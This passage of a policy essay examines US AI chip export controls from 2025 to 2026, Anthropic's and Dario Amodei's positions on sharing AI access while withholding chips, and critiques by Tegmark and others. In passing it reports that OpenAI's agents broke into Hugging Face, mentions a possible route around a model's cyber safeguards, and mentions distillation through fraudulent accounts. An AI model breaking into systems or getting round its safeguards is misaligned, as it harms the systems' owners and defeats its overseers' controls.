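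American companies and foreign policy researchers mostly attacked the rule for other reasons. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the technology industry group TechNet asked the new administration to review the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) described how restrictions on China and a few other countries had grown into a system that dictated where buyers could put chips and how they had to secure them. A government that has done nothing wrong may resent such terms and look for another supplier. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already pointed to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as states with AI ambitions and growing influence.

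Some critics want the United States to sell widely instead. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that America gained its lead in operating systems and cloud computing by making its products indispensable abroad. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* makes a case for promoting American AI overseas alongside controls. Both arguments are based on American advantage, and the policies would help only those poorer countries that can pay.

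The main reply is that China has had few chips to spare. Its own developers have much less compute than their American rivals, so a buyer turned away by Nvidia could not easily have filled a large data centre with Chinese chips in 2025. That reply weakens as Chinese production grows, and it does not address models. A country can already download leading Chinese models for free, and a cap on American hardware gives it one more reason to build on them. But AEI cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, so China may not be a dependable alternative either.

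Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper and of GovAI's report, published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) with the research organisation RAND the day after the government announced the rule. Its subtitle raises the question of whether export controls can create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The rule is better described as an attempt to create that ecosystem than as a simple ban on chips for poorer countries. It tightly capped ordinary licences but set looser limits for approved operators, which gave buyers a strong reason to adopt American security standards or rent from American clouds. Whether they would have done so depended on how quickly the bureau could approve applicants, and the bureau never had to show how quickly it could.

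Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "strongly supports" the framework, which it considered essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling. It asked the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it, partly by lowering the small-order exemption, which smugglers could use. Thirty front companies, each buying up to the limit, could collect about 51,000 H100s in a year. Anthropic also favoured letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

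A lower exemption would have had little effect on most poor countries, provided it still covered a few hundred chips. A company like Cassava, though, would have needed a licence for even a modest cluster. Anthropic's position fits its stated worries about dangerous AI, but the company also competes with foreign developers for customers and chips, and limits on those developers' chip purchases would help it compete for both.

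### Withdrawal, and the rules since

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The bureau stopped enforcing the rule immediately.

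The worldwide licence requirement nevertheless stayed in the regulations. More than a year later, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026) confirmed that the bureau was enforcing it only for countries listed for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons, and for companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that exporters were unsure whether an older control on Chinese-owned firms abroad had lapsed, because the 2025 rule had absorbed it. The bureau confirmed in mid-2026 that the older control still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to check who ultimately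 owns each customer, wherever the customer operates.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened policy towards China by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Capping chip exports to Kenya is hard to justify on safety grounds while the government considers sales to China, the rival that the cap was meant to keep chips from.

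In July 2026, the US gave the UAE special terms that let its government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. The terms also cover eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, all listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). The two Emirati firms lose this status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval. The bureau justified the change by citing the country's export controls, but also its military cooperation and over $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Few poor countries could offer anything comparable, whereas the 2025 rule had at least applied the same cap to every country in the middle group.

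The replacement for third countries arrived in November 2026 and has no national cap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for the country groups that had them before 2025 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US can still bring chips to those five countries without a licence. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries."

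For most of Africa, this is more permissive than the 2025 rule. A Kenyan university with no Chinese parent or large Chinese customers generally needs no licence, however many chips it buys. Brazil is worse off than during the period of non-enforcement, because its own companies now need licences that their American competitors in Brazil do not.

### Selling chips with conditions attached

A government that fears diversion might allow more chip exports if it could check where the chips went. CNAS has worked on this for several years. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building the checks into the chips themselves. They noted that many devices already have the basic parts needed for this. An iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised software, for example, and Google uses similar features to verify that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

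A location check could work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. A seller could use this check to confirm that chips sold to Nairobi had not gone to another continent, though it might miss a much shorter move across a border.

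Usage conditions go further. A chip might need a new digital licence every few months to keep working at full speed, or be unable to join a cluster above a certain size. A supplier could then sell chips to a country with weak institutions and stop renewing the licences if the chips went missing.

Nobody has shown that such controls would withstand a determined state with physical possession of the chips and a good laboratory. Aarne and colleagues said that existing features needed hardening before governments could rely on them against such opponents. If someone extracted the secret key, a smuggled chip could appear to be anywhere. A location check also can't tell who is using a chip remotely, the problem the November 2026 rule addresses. Owning a chip that a foreign government can switch off gives little more independence than renting one.

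A CNAS commentary (2024) gave another reason for caution. It noted that Nvidia had redesigned products to sell around earlier limits, and that controls on physical goods such as semiconductors had proved difficult to make work. By July 2025, CNAS (2025) was recommending diplomacy backed by American leadership in compute over "compute containment." More recently, CNAS researchers Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan have argued that AI agreements with China need verification. Wider chip sales to other countries would need it too.

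Companies that rent out compute can already monitor its use and end the service without special hardware. The 2025 rule relied on this ability when it let companies in partner countries rent out compute to customers elsewhere, as long as the amount was too small to train a controlled model. The weak point is identifying the real user, since the customer may be acting for someone else.

The customer, in turn, has to trust the provider's government. On 12 June 2026 the bureau directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who describe the order in an essay for Lawfare, doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading at all. The order concerned finished models, but a government can cut off rented chips just as quickly. A hospital abroad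 that depended on either would have no say in the decision and no time to prepare. Suppliers could reduce this risk by promising notice periods or letting customers run a smaller open model locally as a fallback.

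## Dario Amodei's proposal to share AI's benefits but withhold the chips

A supplier can easily cut off a foreign customer, which is a drawback for the customer but lets the supplier serve countries it would not trust with chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has built a proposal around this. In essays and an interview since October 2024, he has argued that the United States and its allies should keep advanced chips from China and other adversaries while spreading AI's benefits widely, partly by selling access to finished models.

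### Growth for poor countries, and a price for it

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei guessed at what might happen in the developing world in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Output per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he wrote that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer and did little for the rest. He was most hopeful about health. He thought perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time, partly because some advances, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, are easy to distribute.

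Amodei's "dream scenario" for the economy is growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so it would need roughly the full decade to reach his target, China's current level. At 10 per cent a year, with only one of these sources, it would reach about $5,200 in a decade.

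Amodei called this a goal, not a forecast. He was less sure about growth than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way and automation may hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. None of it requires a poor country to own chips, but half of the growth depends on finance ministries taking advice from AI, which in most poor countries would mean a foreign company's model. Amodei asked how to reconcile this with self-determination but did not answer the question.

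Later in the same essay, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure, while offering a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, and hoped that even the adversaries would eventually prefer the deal to competing.

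The essay's case for sharing AI's benefits with everyone conflicts with its plan to use them as an incentive to join a coalition. If rich countries owe these benefits to every human being, as Amodei wrote when discussing the poor, then the coalition can't withhold a malaria vaccine from a country that refuses to join. But if it never withholds anything, countries gain no extra benefits by joining. The coalition could guarantee medicine to everyone and bargain with the other benefits, but Amodei did not make that distinction.

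### Why China should not get millions of chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to some of the best American ones and apparently much cheaper to train. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls now mattered more, although many people had concluded from R1 that they had failed. He guessed that better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, but said companies spend the savings on smarter models, the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

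If China could get those chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses of AI. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. 404 Media objected in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* that these are not the only choices. Both scenarios do leave out any arrangement in which other countries have a say, such as a jointly governed pool of compute.

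DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the relevant generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei said the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion.

This reasoning gives little ground for denying chips to poor countries. The 12,000 chips that Cassava planned for five African countries are about 1 per cent of a million. The remaining risks are that someone diverts the chips, a Chinese company rents them, or a government seizes a data centre. Amodei discussed seizure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (early 2026). He wrote that undemocratic countries with large data centres could run frontier models but not develop them, so he ranked these countries as a smaller danger than either the Chinese Communist Party or abuse by democracies that lead in AI.

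### A two-year lead, with six months for safety

Amodei also defends chip controls as a way to make AI safer, most fully in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the *ChinaTalk* podcast, published in February 2025. He argued that if the United States and China are level, neither can slow down without falling behind. Opponents of any American safety law can then say that China will jump ahead, and Amodei said they are right. With a two-year lead, however, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. Chip controls widen the lead by slowing China, whereas speeding up American development would leave less time for care.

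Amodei thought two years was the largest gap anyone could achieve, and that even this was possible only if companies could stop foreign governments from stealing their models. He accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expected the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest. His argument therefore supports a temporary restriction, though he gave no date for lifting it.

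More than a year later, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) put the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months. It estimated that the lead at the time was at least several months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar figure. Six months of safety work would fit within a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it would use up most or all of a lead of several months. After nearly four years of chip controls, the United States did not have the lead the argument depends on. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and the copying of American models. That may be correct, but then the plan relies on enforcement working much better than it has so far.

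American rivals are a more immediate problem. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that stopped for six months on its own would probably fall behind other American companies before any Chinese one. In 2025 Amodei proposed a single law that would bind all American companies, and he was still proposing one in November 2026. By then Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a quarter of a six-month pause.

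His estimate of the time needed seems to have grown, too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States took that time out of a lead of 12 to 24 months, it would have at most a year left and possibly nothing. This may be why he now also wants coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. He would keep the export controls in the meantime, so China would have to agree to a slowdown with a country that is deliberately holding it back.

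### Selling the answers and keeping the model

Schneider suggested that Amodei's hopes for human flourishing conflicted with his support for export controls, since a sixth of humanity lives in China. Amodei replied that the two positions belong to a single worldview. He argued that anyone who receives a powerful model can use it for military as well as other purposes, but a company can keep the model and sell its services through an API. The company could rent China extensive access to the model for work on cancer drugs or energy production, and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs, locating nuclear submarines or orbital weapons.

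Those examples are easy to tell apart, but many real requests are not. A chemist who wants to predict whether a molecule is toxic may be screening a medicine or looking for a poison. An engineer can split a weapons project into dozens of ordinary questions about materials and control software. Civilian progress also adds to military strength. Anthropic's 2028 paper warns that frontier AI will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials.

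Filters also let some dangerous requests through and refuse some harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in every million are dangerous, and a filter stops 99 per cent of these but also refuses 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In every million requests, it lets one dangerous request through and refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with its Fable 5 model. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a method that defeats them across the board, but many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic also suspected that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant.

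Developers can use even a stronger model's permitted answers to train a cheaper one, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models. A customer who asks only about cancer drugs could still collect training data, and an account in a hospital's name may not belong to a hospital.

Separating uses is therefore likely to work worst with China, whose government and companies have the money and motive to get around the filters. It should work much better for a clinic in Malawi, a country that was never the main reason for withholding chips, because the clinic has nothing to hide.

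### Everyone, or members only

By June 2026 Amodei had made the entente proposal more specific. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a global coalition whose members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. It would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards. He wanted joining to become steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so.

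| Date | What Amodei offered | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A share of AI's benefits | Countries that support the coalition, and its adversaries if they stop competing |
| January and February 2025 | The benefits in science, medicine and energy, through model access | Everyone, including China |
| June 2026 | Chips and chip-making equipment | Members of the coalition |
| June 2026 | Faster spread of AI's economic benefits | Members, with a hope that coordination would also help developing countries |

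For a poor democracy, this proposal could be better than the 2025 US rule because members would face no cap. But sharing freely presumably means selling without restrictions, and for most poor countries money was a bigger obstacle than the cap. The essay proposes no fund, subsidy or reserved computing time for them, and its one sentence about bringing AI's benefits to developing countries gives harmonised drug approval as an example. Members would also have to test frontier models, protect civil liberties and keep chips from adversaries. All of this takes a capable state, so the state capacity problem in the 2024 paper would also affect which countries could join.

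Amodei also leaves unclear what would happen to a country that is neither a member nor an adversary. In one passage he would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. Many poor countries with undemocratic but unthreatening governments fall between the two. Under the stricter version, their citizens would go without chips because of governments they did not choose.

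Anthropic's 2028 paper supports broader access to hardware, for commercial and strategic reasons. It recommends that Washington promote exports of American chips and models, and warns that poor countries could otherwise buy their chips from China, as cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through the Global South.

### What Anthropic sells, and to whom

Anthropic does not itself offer China the trade that Amodei described. It does not provide its models there. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by groups based in countries it does not serve, so a Chinese-owned cancer laboratory in Singapore cannot buy Claude for any purpose. Anthropic sorts these customers by nationality and ownership rather than by use, which suggests it does not yet trust the separation on which the offer depends. The 2028 paper goes further and recommends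 that policymakers restrict Chinese companies' access to American models.

Friendly countries have also had trouble. The June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came without a detailed explanation and covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working, and the interruption was temporary. By 12 September the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) was using Fable 5.1 to help write *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he worried less about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the supplier can take them back instantly. Customers, however, want access that a supplier can't withdraw so easily.

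Anthropic also decides for itself who gets its most capable models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners in its Project Glasswing programme. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits, including people in countries with no partner in the programme. But if a poor country's tax authority runs its own software, it gets no such help unless Anthropic selects it. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, private organisations and the UK's AISI test the model's safeguards. AISI was the only foreign government body it named.

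Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause applies equally to American and foreign customers, and Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay does not affect existing models. Still, the pause limits how well model access can substitute for chips, because a country that relies on an API gets frontier models only when the developer considers them safe to sell, while a country with its own chips can keep developing what it has. Vonk had already remarked in September on how far public models lag behind those inside the laboratories.

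Amodei's proposal suits Anthropic's business, which earns money by selling model access. A country that rents models instead of training its own is a customer, not a competitor. When Schneider raised the margin that Anthropic takes on each API call, Amodei answered that publishing the weights would change little, because someone has to run any model on a cloud and will charge a margin. That is a fair point about prices, but a country with the weights can choose who runs the model. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose on the news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But refusing Chinese-owned customers costs Anthropic revenue that a company interested only in sales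 would not give up. Its co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. If much of that went to poor countries, it could help them more than API access, and no one could take it back.

### Whether the strategy feeds the race

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, called the entente a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to the first essay. He argued that "scaling quickly" means racing to build AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. He expects developers to build such AI before they know how to control it, in which case it doesn't matter who finishes first. A lead helps only if the leader can use the extra time to make the system safe.

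Tegmark proposed that each country set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow any "tool AI" that people can control. More general systems would have to wait until developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He thinks tool AI could deliver almost everything people now hope for, including progress on the UN's development goals. If so, poor countries would lose little by waiting. However, he expects the United States and China to coerce everyone else into adopting their standards, so that companies cannot avoid them by moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments. Poorer countries would therefore have no more say in his plan than in Amodei's.

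Amodei has since moved part of the way towards his critics. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that nobody had evidence strong enough to make two superpowers stop, and that finding such evidence should be the top priority for people who want a pause. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he called for the whole industry to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

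Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second place. He agreed with Amodei that the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions. *America First*, another response to the debate about pacing, goes further, arguing that if only the United States can produce a frontier model, it might be able to slow down without an agreement with China. The lead would then be a reason to stop and do the safety work now, and would be hard to use as a reason to keep scaling quickly.

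Tegmark and Amodei disagree largely because they differ on which outcome they fear more. People who think developers will probably lose control of advanced AI see little gain in democracies winning the race, while those who think control is achievable and expect AI to make dictatorships permanent have good reason to want democracies ahead. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, disputes the second view on other grounds, calling the division into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic and pointing to the US military's record. Amodei partly agrees, since he lists both democracies and AI companies among the possible abusers of AI and wants legal limits on each. Those limits would mainly protect the citizens of the countries that adopt them. A government in Africa or Latin America that relied on the coalition would have no vote in American elections and no standing in most American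 courts, and Amodei has not proposed giving it any means of appeal if the coalition's leader cut it off.
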